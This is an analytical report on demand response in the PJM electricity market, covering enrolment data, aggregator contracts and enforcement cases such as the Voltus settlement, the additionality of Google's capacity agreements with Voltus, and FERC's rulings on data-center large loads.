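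In a January filing, PJM (2026) pointed out that CPower's previous owner, LS Power, also owned power plants, so the sale changed little. It also quoted FERC's earlier finding that demand response does "not present the same level of physical withholding concern" as generation, partly because it consists of many separate customers. That is a good reason not to force a factory to offer its reductions, but a weaker one for letting an aggregator's owner decide how much of its customers' capacity to sell. For now, holding capacity back could not raise the price because the auctions already clear at the cap, but the owner would again have an incentive to do so if prices fell below it.

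### Sites and megawatts

McAnany counts 20,883 sites with a capacity commitment for 2025/26. The *2025 Demand Response Operations Markets Activity Report* (McAnany, 2025) lists 16,355 for the year before. The number of sites rose by 28% and committed megawatts by 19%, so the average site shrank slightly, to 422 kilowatts. The table shows the totals and six of PJM's 20 zones.

| Zone | Sites, 2024/25 | Sites, 2025/26 | Megawatts, 2024/25 | Megawatts, 2025/26 | Average site, 2025/26 (kilowatts) |
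|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Electric Power | 1,704 | 2,131 | 1,654 | 1,744 | 818 |
| Northern Ohio (ATSI) | 1,325 | 1,366 | 667 | 1,208 | 884 |
| Chicago area (ComEd) | 2,531 | 4,295 | 993 | 1,197 | 279 |
| Dominion | 1,230 | 1,668 | 660 | 779 | 467 |
| East Kentucky | 22 | 21 | 321 | 350 | 16,700 |
| Metropolitan Edison, Pennsylvania | 545 | 1,373 | 143 | 159 | 116 |
| All of PJM | 16,355 | 20,883 | 7,414 | 8,821 | 422 |

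Growth in megawatts depends much more on large commitments than on the number of sites. Northern Ohio added only 41 sites but accounted for 38% of PJM's growth in megawatts. Metropolitan Edison's zone added 828 sites but only 16 megawatts, or about 20 kilowatts per new site.

A registered site can include more than one building, because PJM's rules let an aggregator combine small customers across a whole zone. More than 2 million customers participate, or about a hundred for every site, so most of them are probably homes in utility or thermostat programs.

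The economic program relies on larger customers. Its 1,543 sites average about 2 megawatts each. Three zones, all with territory in or near the Ohio Valley, provide 61% of the total. About 960 megawatts are registered only in this program and have no capacity commitment.

The aggregator Enel X lists cold stores, food processors, universities, malls and offices among its customers. They reduce their electricity use by dimming lights, adjusting heating and cooling, slowing pumps, changing freezer settings or moving industrial processes by a few hours. Some data centers also take part, including cryptocurrency mining sites, which PJM counts under "plug load".

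### Generators and batteries

Much of the reduction in demand on the grid comes from customers who switch to their own generators or batteries rather than use less electricity. In a February report, PJM (2025) counted 2,124 megawatts of generators and batteries with a capacity commitment at customers' sites. That equals 29% of the megawatts registered for 2024/25, but the true share is probably lower because aggregators don't always sell a machine's full output.

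Diesel accounts for 73% of the generators' megawatts and natural gas for 26%. Neither fuel would meet the carbon-free condition in Google's contract. About a quarter of the generating capability (some 570 megawatts) comes from generators with permits only for emergencies. The generators' megawatts fell by almost half in 2016/17, after the 2015 court ruling on emergency engines.

Batteries are most visible in the regulation market, where their share of demand response rose by half in 2024. Electric water heaters provided the rest of the demand response there.

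### What limits home batteries

PJM pays an ordinary demand response site only for using less power from the grid. Such a site does not take part in the market when it sends power out (PJM, 2025). If a house is using 2 kilowatts and its battery can supply 5, the battery can offset only those 2. The other 3 could supply the neighbours but would earn nothing as demand response.

Counting exports from the equipment already enrolled would add little. PJM found that only 39 sites with a generator or battery had an agreement to send power to the grid, and estimated that they could export about 30 megawatts in total. The rule matters more for future home batteries, which can often supply far more than a house uses.

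Many homes with solar panels face another restriction. Under net metering, the utility credits their bills for the power they export, so selling the same power in the wholesale market could get them paid twice. *PJM 2222 FERC Order Compliance* (Belenky, 2024) quotes FERC's instruction that these homes may sell exports only in the markets for services such as reserves and regulation, not as energy or capacity. They may still sell reductions in their own use. The monitor would also bar them from selling services such as reserves and regulation if they already receive retail compensation for those services.

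The monitor wants PJM to replace hourly readings with five-minute data from meters at each site, as in New England. Operators would see more accurately what customers are doing, but a suitable meter would cost more per kilowatt for a house that saves 1 kilowatt than for a factory that saves 5,000.

State regulators can also keep customers out, because FERC lets them bar aggregators from enrolling the customers of larger utilities. FERC (2026) ended an inquiry into this opt-out in April and left the opt-out in place.

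### Mixed aggregations and Order No. 2222

FERC issued Order No. 2222 in 2020 to open wholesale markets to groups of distributed energy resources, including mixed groups of batteries, generators and flexible demand. Neil Chatterjee, who chaired FERC at the time, is now a strategic adviser to Voltus.

PJM's rules for these groups take effect on 1 February 2028, more than seven years after the order. FERC (2023) rejected an earlier request to postpone their entry into the capacity market. PJM expected the software changes alone to take 24 months, Utility Dive reported. PJM (2024) asked for the 2028 date in October 2024. FERC accepted it in May 2025 and confirmed it in a letter order that July (FERC, 2025). PJM was still updating its procedures and registration software in early 2026, according to *Tracker Report March 2026* (2026).

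The new rules will let a site sell reductions and exports together, but they are stricter about location. An ordinary demand response group can span a whole zone. Belenky (2024) explains in *2222 FERC Order Review* that a group under the new rules must connect at a single node, a point on the network where PJM calculates a price, with limited exceptions. The local utility also has 60 days to review the group.

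A site must choose between the two models. The new one offers no obvious advantage for a thermostat program, because thermostats don't export power and it may be hard to find enough participating homes at one node. A group of large home batteries could benefit more, as long as the homes are not on net metering.

Monitoring Analytics wants to tighten the rules further by limiting each group to 5 megawatts and removing the exceptions that let a group span several nodes. Voltus would then need at least 214 groups for its October agreement with Google if it used this model for the whole agreement. Requiring a single node makes sense for relieving overloaded lines, but the size limit is harder to justify once all of a group's equipment is at the same node.

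The monitor also objects to utilities selling these groups' services. A utility that reviews its competitors' groups would have a reason to delay them. But utilities were by far the most reliable sellers of ordinary demand response in summer 2025. Separating the review from the sales business might address the conflict without excluding utilities.

The monitor has also proposed barring a group that sells capacity as pure demand response from switching to another status for the same delivery year. PJM has not adopted this proposal.

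### How aggregators and customers share the money and the risk

Aggregators' contracts are private, but FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025), which settled a case against Voltus, describes the company's contracts from 2016 to 2020. Those contracts included a "best estimate" of how much the customer could cut its electricity use, and frequently entitled the customer to a share of the payments Voltus obtained "owing to Customer's performance". The order doesn't give the percentage.

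Under such a contract, most of the risk can fall on the aggregator. Suppose PJM pays $100 for a factory's commitment and the factory's share is 70%. If the factory passes its test, it receives $70 and the aggregator keeps $30. If it fails completely, PJM charges the aggregator at least $120. If the aggregator then pays the factory nothing but doesn't pass on the penalty, it loses at least $20 overall. The factory loses its $70 but owes nothing, which makes signing up easier and gives it less reason to stop work when stopping is expensive.

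A customer can also use two aggregators, one for its capacity commitment and another for the energy and reserve markets. Only about 1% of the megawatts committed for 2024/25 were registered in the form normally used for this arrangement.

### The Voltus settlement and other enforcement cases

FERC's case concerned Voltus's conduct between October 2016 and June 2020 in the market run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), PJM's neighbour to the west. Voltus and its former chief executive, Gregg Dixon, agreed to FERC's account of the facts but neither admitted nor denied the alleged violations.

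Voltus registered some customers without their knowledge and others for larger reductions than they had agreed to. One company told Voltus that its sites "cannot reduce power at all", but Voltus registered it for 5 megawatts, sold the capacity in two auctions and received $20,987. Another company's contract estimated a cut of 21 megawatts, and Voltus registered it for 41.1.

To find more customers, Voltus wrote a program that submitted tens of millions of possible account numbers to the website of the utility Ameren Illinois. When a number matched a real account, the program collected data that Voltus could use to register the customer. For 2019/20, Voltus registered a group of 144 such customers as a 146-megawatt resource. It gave MISO simulated test results showing that nearly all of the customers could shut down completely.

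| MISO planning year | Megawatts sold without a contract or above the contracted amount | Share of Voltus's MISO portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 219 | 96% |
| 2018/19 | 295 | 49% |
| 2019/20 | 326 | 45% |
| 2020/21 | 231 | 29% |

The 96% mostly reflects customers who withdrew when the auction price turned out to be low. Voltus kept $119,678 in payments for their capacity and told some of them that no money was available.

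Voltus said it sold capacity from a "pipeline" of customers it expected to sign, and that this was common in the industry. A MISO employee had confirmed in 2016 that Voltus didn't need to submit proof of contracts, and MISO let it replace some customers after the auction. But Voltus never told MISO that the customers it was replacing had no contracts. In 2019/20 it replaced 46% of the uncontracted or excess megawatts with contracted customers.

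FERC's enforcement staff concluded that Dixon had engaged in a fraudulent scheme and that Voltus had violated MISO's rules. Voltus agreed to give up $7.1 million in revenue and pay a $10.9 million penalty. Dixon agreed to pay $1 million, leave the board and take no further role at the company. Voltus must also send FERC annual compliance reports for two years from January 2025, so FERC was still monitoring the company when it announced the October 2026 agreement with Google. FERC can extend the reporting by up to two years.

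MISO has since tightened its rules. In spring 2020 it stopped letting Voltus replace customers after the auction. Since October 2021, aggregators have had to upload the signature pages of their customer contracts.

PJM's tests would expose many customers who didn't know they were enrolled, because most would keep using power as usual, but the tests might not expose a closed factory, since PJM credits a low load whatever the reason. Voltus registered one site in MISO months after it had permanently closed. The monitor has recommended that PJM's rules require aggregators to end or change registrations for bankrupt or closed sites, but PJM has not adopted this.

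Other companies besides Voltus have faced such cases. Ketchup Caddy, a small aggregator, sold 211 megawatts in MISO's 2019 auction, and one of its co-owners later gave up about $525,000 in a settlement with FERC. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2023) settled an investigation into whether OhmConnect had offered reductions in California that it could not reasonably expect to deliver. CPower settled allegations about its offers in New England in 2022, according to K&L Gates' *FERC Approves Enforcements Settlements With Two Demand Response Providers* (2023).

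Customers who sell their own reductions can face penalties too. Big River Steel, which took part in MISO's demand response market, paid a $6 million penalty and returned $15.9 million under a settlement listed in FERC (2023).

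## What Google is buying from Voltus and whether it is new

Google's two agreements with Voltus cover 1,170 megawatts, which the companies present as new capacity. Voltus says these megawatts are in addition to those it already offers in PJM's auction. But they are new to PJM only if the customers would not otherwise have sold their reductions in electricity use through another aggregator or program, and the companies have published too little to show how many customers this applies to.

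### The June and October agreements

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Up to 100 accredited megawatts a year | Another 1,070 megawatts |
| Length | Three years | Through 2040 |
| Timing | Starts in 2027 | Three or four years to build |
| Equipment | Batteries, smart thermostats and other flexible equipment | Similar, but no fossil-fueled backup generators |

Voltus (2026) announced that the June agreement covers up to 100 megawatts "each year". That could mean the same 100 megawatts in all three years, or 300 megawatts by the end. The October announcement counts the June agreement as 100 megawatts, which supports the smaller figure.

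The figure of three or four years comes from Heatmap News, while St. John reports that Google hasn't shared a timeline. Both can be true, because a rough building period doesn't specify how many megawatts will be ready each year. Voltus's chief executive, Dana Guernsey, told Heatmap that the first phase is already oversubscribed, although it won't start operating until 2027.

To add 1,070 megawatts in that time, Voltus needs to add roughly 270 to 360 megawatts a year. A year before the October agreement, Guernsey said the company was growing by about a gigawatt a year across North America. She told St. John, in *Can crowdsourcing help solve the data-center power crunch?*, that Voltus could usually find "a couple hundred megawatts" in a given territory by 2027 or 2028. PJM contains many territories, so the pace looks achievable, but Google's contract would take up about a third of the company's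 growth if it adds a gigawatt a year.

The June figure is in accredited megawatts, but press coverage of the October agreement doesn't specify whether its 1,070 megawatts are accredited or nominal. If all 1,170 megawatts are accredited, Voltus needs about 1,300 nominal megawatts at the 90% rate for 2029/30. That is roughly 3,100 sites of the average size now enrolled in PJM, or 1.3 million homes if each saves 1 kilowatt. If the October megawatts are nominal, they would count as about 960 accredited megawatts.

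### What the companies have not disclosed

Neither company has published the price, the penalties if Voltus falls short, or the locations of the customers. They also haven't said how much of the capacity will come from batteries and how much from customers who turn equipment off.

Caroline Golin, Google's former head of global energy, said on a podcast that Voltus was the only provider in the region willing to take on the accreditation risk, according to Latitude Media. If PJM credits the customers with less capacity than expected, Voltus bears the cost. Golin was speaking before the October agreement, whose terms may differ.

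That risk is considerable in a contract that runs through 2040, since the accreditation rate for demand response has moved between 69% and 92% in a few years. If Voltus enrolled 1,300 nominal megawatts and the rate fell from 90% to 69%, its accredited capacity would drop from 1,170 megawatts to 897. Replacing the lost 273 megawatts at the 2026/27 auction price would cost about $33 million a year.

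A separate risk is that the customers deliver less than they promised. If they delivered 67% of their nominal commitments, as PJM's customers did in summer 2025, 1,300 megawatts of commitments would yield about 870 megawatts. PJM would penalize Voltus under the rules for all aggregators, but it is unclear whether Google would also get money back.

The locations matter because reductions scattered across PJM can't relieve an overloaded substation next to a data center. Johannes Pfeifenberger of The Brattle Group, a consultancy, made this point to St. John in 2025, and Guernsey agreed that the model works only where capacity is the problem. Google hasn't said which of its data centers the megawatts are meant to support.

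### How the megawatts could reach the grid

Voltus could sell the megawatts in PJM's capacity auction and collect an extra payment from Google. For example, if the contract price were $400 per megawatt per day and the auction price were $329.17, Google would pay the remaining $70.83. For 1,170 accredited megawatts, Google would pay about $30 million a year. Load-serving entities would pay the other $141 million and recover it from their customers.

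Under direct delivery, Voltus would transfer the megawatts to a load-serving entity, which would use them to meet its capacity requirement. Google would pay the whole $400, or about $171 million a year, and the load-serving entity would need less capacity from other sellers. This arrangement is simplest for utilities that cover their requirement with their own plants and contracts, which PJM allows as an alternative to buying in the auction.

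A utility could also subtract the reductions from its demand forecast, so that PJM would buy less capacity for the region. Nobody could then sell the same reductions as supply, because PJM would otherwise count each megawatt twice.

The published descriptions of the deals support direct delivery. Latitude Media reports that Voltus and the data center company negotiate the deals bilaterally, outside the auction, and that Voltus delivers the capacity to the load-serving entity. According to Latitude Media, large data center companies have long transferred accredited capacity to utilities this way, and Voltus has adapted the method to virtual power plants.

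Google did something similar in a 2025 agreement with Indiana Michigan Power, when it transferred credits for some of the carbon-free energy it had contracted to help the utility meet its capacity requirement. Guernsey told St. John that Google could just as easily have used a virtual power plant.

The emphasis on accredited capacity also makes the forecast route unlikely, because a lower forecast doesn't require PJM to accredit anything. The main (base) auction is less likely for the early years, because by October 2026 PJM had already held it for every delivery year through 2028/29. Unless Voltus had already sold the megawatts there, it would have to deliver them directly or use the smaller auctions that PJM holds closer to each delivery year.

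All of this evidence concerns the June agreement or Voltus's general model. The companies have not named a load-serving entity for the October agreement, and they could still use more than one route. The route affects who pays. Guernsey has argued that the model makes large developers, not ordinary consumers, pay for the capacity that data centers need. That would be true if Google paid the full price for direct delivery, but much less so if it only topped up an auction payment.

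PJM's 2028/29 requirement is about 0.94 accredited megawatts per megawatt of peak demand, so 1,170 accredited megawatts would cover about 1,245 megawatts of data centers. Whether a utility or PJM would give Google credit for that depends on federal and state rules.

### Whether the capacity is new

Capacity is "additional" if it would not exist without the contract:

*Additional capacity = capacity available with the contract − capacity available without it*

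Google's *We've signed a first-of-its-kind agreement with Voltus* describes the June megawatts as "new electricity capacity". In October, Guernsey told St. John that the gigawatt is in addition to what Voltus already bids into PJM's capacity market. Her comparison covers only Voltus's own sales. Whether the deal adds capacity to the market as a whole depends on the total from all sellers, which may grow by less than a gigawatt.

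The table shows the difference for three customers that can each reduce their use of grid power by 2 megawatts.

| Customer | Change in Voltus's capacity | Change in PJM's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A business that buys a battery because of the contract | +2 megawatts | +2 megawatts |
| A factory that has never sold its reductions | +2 megawatts | +2 megawatts, or none if it would have enrolled anyway |
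| A factory that leaves another aggregator | +2 megawatts | None, unless the other aggregator replaces it |

#### A new battery

A battery bought because of the contract is clearly additional, and the length of Google's commitment makes such purchases more likely. PJM's auction sets a price for only one delivery year at a time, and that price rose more than tenfold between 2024/25 and 2026/27, so a business would struggle to plan a long-lived investment around it. Guernsey says more than a decade of contracted revenue can justify installing batteries. Voltus bought a battery startup, Brightfield AI, in June.

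Some businesses would have bought batteries anyway. A factory can lower its own capacity bill by running on a battery during PJM's five summer peaks. If it had planned to do that, PJM would have needed less capacity even without Google's contract.

Some of the batteries in Voltus's program already exist. PV Tech's *Sunrun signs VPP ‘bring your own capacity’ deal with Voltus* reports that Sunrun, which installs home solar panels and batteries, will supply capacity from some of its thousands of residential systems in PJM and the neighboring MISO market. A home battery that already discharges every evening to save its owner money adds less capacity to the grid than one that sits idle until PJM calls on it.

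#### A newly enrolled factory

A factory that enrols for the first time may not need new equipment. When Voltus (2025) launched the program, it offered data centers "additional" capacity and described the method as "leveraging existing flexibility on the grid". These descriptions are compatible because the factory could always have stopped its machines, but PJM couldn't rely on it to do so until it committed.

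It is harder to know whether the factory would have enrolled without Google. High auction prices alone would probably have attracted some of Voltus's new customers, since many more sites enrolled in 2025/26 as prices jumped. But aggregators offered slightly fewer megawatts for 2028/29 than for 2025/26, which suggests that a contract with a longer commitment or a better price could bring in more.

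If a customer that takes part only in PJM's economic program joined Google's portfolio, PJM would gain a firm promise that the customer will cut its electricity use when called on. The additional reduction in demand could be smaller than the amount promised, because the customer might already cut its use when a shortage pushes up energy prices.

#### A factory that changes aggregator

A factory that moves from another aggregator to Voltus adds no capacity to PJM by itself. But the other aggregator still owes PJM any capacity it has sold. If it enrols a new factory as a replacement, PJM gains 2 megawatts. If it can't find a replacement, it pays a charge for the missing capacity.

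Voltus could recruit customers from other aggregators, which is probably the strongest reason to doubt that the gigawatt is new. Voltus has a lot of megawatts to find, and persuading an experienced customer to switch is easier than teaching a new one how to respond. If Google pays more than the auction does, some of its money could go toward outbidding other aggregators for the same factories. The factories would then earn more without adding capacity to the grid.

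Voltus could also move customers between its portfolios. Suppose it already sells 2 megawatts in the auction from a factory that pauses production, and then enrols an office building with a 2-megawatt diesel generator. It could assign the factory to Google and replace it in the auction with the office building. Google's portfolio would remain free of fossil fuels and Voltus's total would grow by 2 megawatts, but all the growth would come from diesel. The contract may prohibit such swaps, but the companies haven't said so.

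#### How to check

Legislation in Illinois defines "new" more simply. Its definition includes "a demand-side load reduction measure created after the effective date", as quoted in a presentation to PJM on behalf of Voltus and three other companies (Stack Energy Consulting, 2026). A new battery would qualify, and a newly enrolled factory probably would too, if enrolling counts as creating a measure. The definition should exclude a factory that only switches aggregators, but a regulator would have to check more than the date on its new contract.

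A date is much easier to check than what would have happened without Google, but a test based on it would also count customers who would have enrolled anyway. PJM's registration records could provide a better test. If Voltus identified the sites in Google's portfolio, PJM could report how many megawatts came from sites that had no capacity commitment in, say, the previous two years. It could also check whether Voltus's other commitments had shrunk.

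Such a check would be better evidence than the company's assurance. Voltus's settlement over its earlier sales in MISO shows how far an aggregator's claimed megawatts can differ from what its customers have promised, though it does not show that the Google portfolio has the same problem.

### What the megawatts would earn at auction

At the 2026/27 auction price, 1,170 accredited megawatts would be worth:

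*1,170 megawatts × $329.17 per megawatt per day × 365 days = $140.6 million a year*

The 100 megawatts in the June agreement account for $12 million of that. The total is about a fifth of what PJM's base auction for 2026/27 pays for all demand response. If Voltus had the full portfolio ready by the start of 2031 and kept it through 2040, ten years at that price would come to $1.4 billion.

The auction price is a useful benchmark, but it can change a great deal over such a long contract:

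| Price basis | Price ($ per megawatt per day) | Annual value of 1,170 accredited megawatts ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 auction | 28.92 | 12 |
| Approximate price floor | 175.00 | 75 |
| 2026/27 auction | 329.17 | 141 |
| 2028/29 simulation without a cap | 554.72 | 237 |

Google might pay more than the auction price because the cap holds that price below what buyers would otherwise pay in a shortage. Brian Janous of Cloverleaf Infrastructure, a data center developer that works with Voltus, told St. John that the market was "still undervaluing capacity" compared with what developers would pay to move faster. Google might also pay more because, unlike PJM, it excludes fossil-fueled generators, which rules out some customers who could respond cheaply, and wants commitments through 2040. Voltus would also want to be paid for taking on the accreditation risk.

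Other factors could lower the price. The contract protects Voltus and its customers if auction prices fall back toward the floor, so they might accept less than $329.17 in return. A large, long contract makes it easier for Voltus to spread the cost of finding customers and installing controls. If the customers can keep earning money from energy savings and reserves, Google doesn't need to cover all their costs.

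Google's net cost could be very different from the contract price. If a utility reduced Google's capacity charges in return for the megawatts, Google would recover part of what it paid Voltus. Otherwise, it would pay Voltus and still pay its normal share of the region's capacity costs. Guernsey has compared the contracts to the power purchase agreements that helped finance solar and wind farms (Trabish, 2026, *What Google's virtual power plant in PJM says about the race*), but that comparison doesn't reveal the price either.

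### Why Google doesn't just use less electricity itself

Google says it is often faster and cheaper to pay other electricity customers. Amanda Peterson Corio, its global head of data center energy, told Utility Dive that a data center's chips can represent "billions and billions of dollars of hardware", which serves customers only while it is running. She said Google may have some flexibility in when it trains AI models but wants to use resources across the whole grid.

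The auction price gives a rough idea of how valuable computing must be for this argument to work. A 100-megawatt data center needs about 94 accredited megawatts of capacity, which would cost $11.3 million a year at $329.17 per megawatt per day. If PJM called for 40 hours of reductions in a year, about as many as some Baltimore customers faced in summer 2025, and the data center shut down completely for those hours, it would lose 4,000 megawatt-hours of computing. Paying others would therefore be cheaper only if each lost megawatt-hour cost Google more than about $2,800.

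That is more than 50 times the average energy price in PJM in 2025, but electricity is only a small part of what an interruption would cost. Google would also lose the use of its chips and might fail to provide a service that customers had paid for. If there were only ten hours of calls, the threshold would rise to about $11,300 per megawatt-hour.

Corio's argument is therefore strongest for services that people use in real time, such as search or a chatbot. It is weaker for work that can wait a few hours or move to another region, because Google would lose little by postponing or moving it. Ben Hertz-Shargel of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie told St. John that most technology companies haven't done the work Google has to make computing flexible, so they have even more reason to pay others.

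Google uses demand response at its own data centers as well as buying it from Voltus. It has shifted some computing between times and places since 2023, and extended this to machine learning after a demonstration with the Omaha Public Power District, according to Latitude Media. By June 2026, its agreements with several US utilities covered 1 gigawatt of demand response at its own data centers, nearly as much as it is now buying from Voltus.

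Google also has public reasons for paying others. Ellen Zuckerman, its head of energy market development for the Americas, described the October agreement as part of an effort "to actively bring our own capacity to the grids that serve us", Stan reported, and said it would bring money to local communities. Flexible data centers could provide the same relief during a shortage, but they wouldn't send payments to local homes and businesses. Those payments may help Google while, as Cooter notes, demand from data centers run by Google and its competitors is pushing up electricity prices.

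## Whether a data center gets credit for bringing capacity

A data center company that pays other customers to use less power during shortages might hope for a faster grid connection, protection from being cut off first, or a lower capacity bill. No PJM rule grants any of these in return. PJM proposed a rule that would have granted protection from being cut off first, but FERC rejected it on 9 October 2026, thirteen days before Google and Voltus announced their one-gigawatt contract.

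| Possible benefit | What PJM's rules offer in December 2026 | What a data center gets for paying others to use less |
|---|---|---|
| Faster connection | A planned interim service, only for data centers next to a power plant | Nothing |
| Protection from being cut off first | No rule puts new data centers first, so there is nothing to be protected from | Nothing |
| Lower capacity bill | A lower bill for using less during summer peaks, and a planned service without capacity charges for data centers next to a power plant | Nothing automatic, though a utility or state could give credit |

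### Faster connection

A large data center usually has to wait for upgrades to the power lines that will serve it. Reductions in electricity use by customers elsewhere don't shorten that wait, because they add no capacity to the local network.

A regional capacity shortage doesn't delay the connection either. The market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large data centers only when it has enough transmission and capacity to serve them reliably, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026). FERC denied the complaint on 23 March. PJM has to identify capacity shortfalls but doesn't have to solve them, RTO Insider reported. A data center can therefore connect without bringing any capacity, and bringing some doesn't move it up the queue.

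FERC has ordered an interim service for data centers built next to a power plant. It lets them draw power before the upgrades are finished, as long as they accept interruptions, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. PJM asked to start the service on 1 June 2029 because its software needs extensive changes, according to Advanced Energy United's *PJM Reliability Backstop Auction*.

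PJM also has a fast track for connecting power plants to the grid, but it doesn't speed up a data center's own connection. Howland (2026), in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*, reports that the fast track will accept up to ten projects a year for two years, each of at least 250 megawatts.

On 16 November, PJM proposed studying connection requests from large users and power plants together in a one-year review, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That could shorten the wait for data centers, but it would probably give little extra benefit to a company that brings a virtual power plant, because thermostats and factory machinery don't need the connection study that a power plant does.

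### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

PJM's members voted on a dozen proposals for large new users on 19 November 2025 and approved none, as Smith recounts. The board then decided, in a letter of 16 January 2026, that large new users could connect without bringing supply, but that PJM would cut their power before calling on emergency demand response. PJM (2026) filed the detailed plan with FERC on 13 August under the name "interim resource adequacy service".

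The plan covered only load that started after 1 June 2027, at sites with a peak of at least 50 megawatts. PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), the board's July version, gives the example of a 30-megawatt site that grows to 60 megawatts, where the added 30 would count as new.

For each delivery year, PJM could cut no more than the smaller of two amounts, its capacity shortfall or the new large load not covered by new capacity. If the shortfall were 6,831 megawatts, as in the 2028/29 auction, and the uncovered load were 10,000 megawatts, PJM could cut up to 68% of the uncovered load in each zone.

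In an emergency, PJM would tell each utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility would have ten minutes to do it. Utilities and states would decide which sites to cut. Data centers could switch to backup generators if their permits allowed it. PJM would normally order these cuts before calling on pre-emergency customers, so an enrolled factory could keep running until the uncovered data centers had reduced their load.

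### How bought-in demand response would have counted

A data center could avoid these cuts by bringing new capacity. The proposed wording of the basic duty mentioned only generation and storage, but demand response also counted under the detailed rules if it came from sites that had not supported a capacity commitment for 2026/27 or any earlier year.

That would have been a workable test of whether Google's megawatts are new, although it would still have counted factories that were going to enroll anyway. The July version also counted a new battery at a site already enrolled.

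The capacity had to be offered in PJM's auctions for ten consecutive delivery years, at a price of zero so that PJM would always accept it. PJM would add the data center's load to the auction's demand and the new capacity to its supply, and it expected the price to stay roughly the same. Google's contract runs through 2040, so any megawatts that start by June 2030 could meet the ten-year requirement.

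An aggregator could also hand over its obligation to another new resource for the rest of the ten years. Under this "bridge to power", as PJM called it, demand response would cover a data center until a new power plant was ready. The July version let the capacity come from anywhere in PJM, although states and utilities could set their own location rules.

The data center would lose its protection if the promised capacity never materialized. The weak point was that it would stay protected if customers enrolled but then failed to respond in an emergency, though the aggregator would face PJM's usual penalties. If the customers enrolled for Google delivered only 67% of their commitments, as PJM's demand response customers did in summer 2025, Google's data centers could keep running at full load while other customers bore the added risk of a blackout.

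### Why FERC rejected the plan

FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large user and a registry of such users, but rejected PJM's plan to cut uncovered users and its rules for bringing new capacity. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found the plan to cut users intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* says FERC found that the rejected parts either appeared to be outside its jurisdiction or lacked the necessary justification.

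PJM had tried to avoid the jurisdiction problem by assigning utilities a number of megawatts and letting them and the states choose the customers. But PJM would still have decided that one class of retail customers loses power before the others. The Supreme Court's 2016 ruling on demand response doesn't settle the jurisdiction question, because it concerned payments to customers who volunteer to use less.

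Two identical data centers, one opening in May 2027 and the other in July, illustrate the discrimination problem. They would strain the grid equally on a hot afternoon, but PJM could have cut power only to the second. PJM argued that new large users belong in a separate class because their growth causes the shortage and they can avoid the cuts by bringing capacity. That is a reasonable argument for charging them more, but a less convincing one for cutting power to only one of two identical data centers.

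The decision left the issue "largely in the hands of states", according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). FERC could still return to the issue. In June, FERC opened a broader proceeding on large users in PJM, and the November filing responds to it. Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026) reports that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if grid operators didn't address its concerns.

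### A lower capacity bill

Even if Voltus delivers Google's megawatts directly to a load-serving entity, Google's bill falls only if its retail contract or tariff passes on the saving.

Like any other customer, a data center can lower its bill by using less power during PJM's five summer peaks. FERC has also ordered PJM to offer a service with no capacity charge for data centers next to a power plant. They would get grid power only when transmission is available and there is no emergency, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. PJM would not have to plan capacity for them. The service suits a company willing to do without grid power in a shortage, whereas Google is paying others to do so.

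PJM's rejected filing would also have affected other customers' bills. Starting with the 2029/30 delivery year, PJM would have excluded new large users from the auction's demand unless they brought capacity. FERC's decision keeps them in that demand, which helps explain why the market monitor wants to postpone the auction planned for December.

### The backstop procurement

PJM also wants to buy capacity outside its regular auctions, in a one-time purchase called the reliability backstop procurement. The White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states backed the idea on 16 January 2026, asking for 15-year contracts to build supply for data centers. They wanted utilities with data centers to pay first and utilities short of capacity to pay the rest, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* (2026).

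PJM filed its version on 31 July. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* gives the main terms:

- PJM would initially aim to buy 6,831 accredited megawatts, the shortfall in the 2028/29 auction.
- Contracts could last up to 15 years, at an average cost of no more than $555 per megawatt per day.
- New demand response and distributed energy resources could compete with new power plants and storage.
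- Load-serving entities would pay, and states would decide how to divide the cost among retail customers.

At the maximum average price, the full amount would cost about $1.4 billion a year, before subtracting any revenue from the capacity auctions. The backstop could give an aggregator an alternative to a contract like Google's, with a similar length and a price ceiling well above the $325 that the latest auction paid.

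Under the filing, PJM would subtract from the amount it planned to buy any capacity that new data centers had already arranged, including through demand response. If all 1,170 of Google's megawatts had been accredited and had qualified, that amount would have fallen by 17%, to about 5,660 megawatts, but Google would not necessarily have received the saving.

FERC accepted the proposal on 29 September but suspended it for five months to examine who should pay, what collateral load-serving entities should post and what happens when a utility leaves PJM. It also encouraged PJM to file a new version. PJM, which had planned to start taking offers the next day, postponed the purchase, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*.

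By early November, PJM had a revised plan that could involve buying as little as 630 megawatts. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said utilities had lowered their forecasts for large users, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). A cut of more than 90% in three months supports the complaint that forecasts include data centers that may never open. Under a 15-year contract, customers would keep paying for such errors long after the expected demand failed to appear.

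The opposite risk is buying too little. Advanced Energy United cites an estimate by the consultancy Aurora Energy Research that the $15 billion of investment originally envisaged would produce 6 to 10 gigawatts. Aurora expected a shortfall of 24 gigawatts by 2030, but that estimate predates the lower forecasts.

### What states require

State rules for large users mostly aim to make them pay for the equipment built to serve them. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission ordered AEP Ohio to charge new data centers above 25 megawatts for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, even if they use less. The requirement lasts up to 12 years. It protects other customers from paying for unused lines, but gives a data center no credit for buying reductions in electricity use elsewhere. A company that signed up for 100 megawatts would still owe the minimum charge for 85 megawatts if it paid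 factories to use less power.

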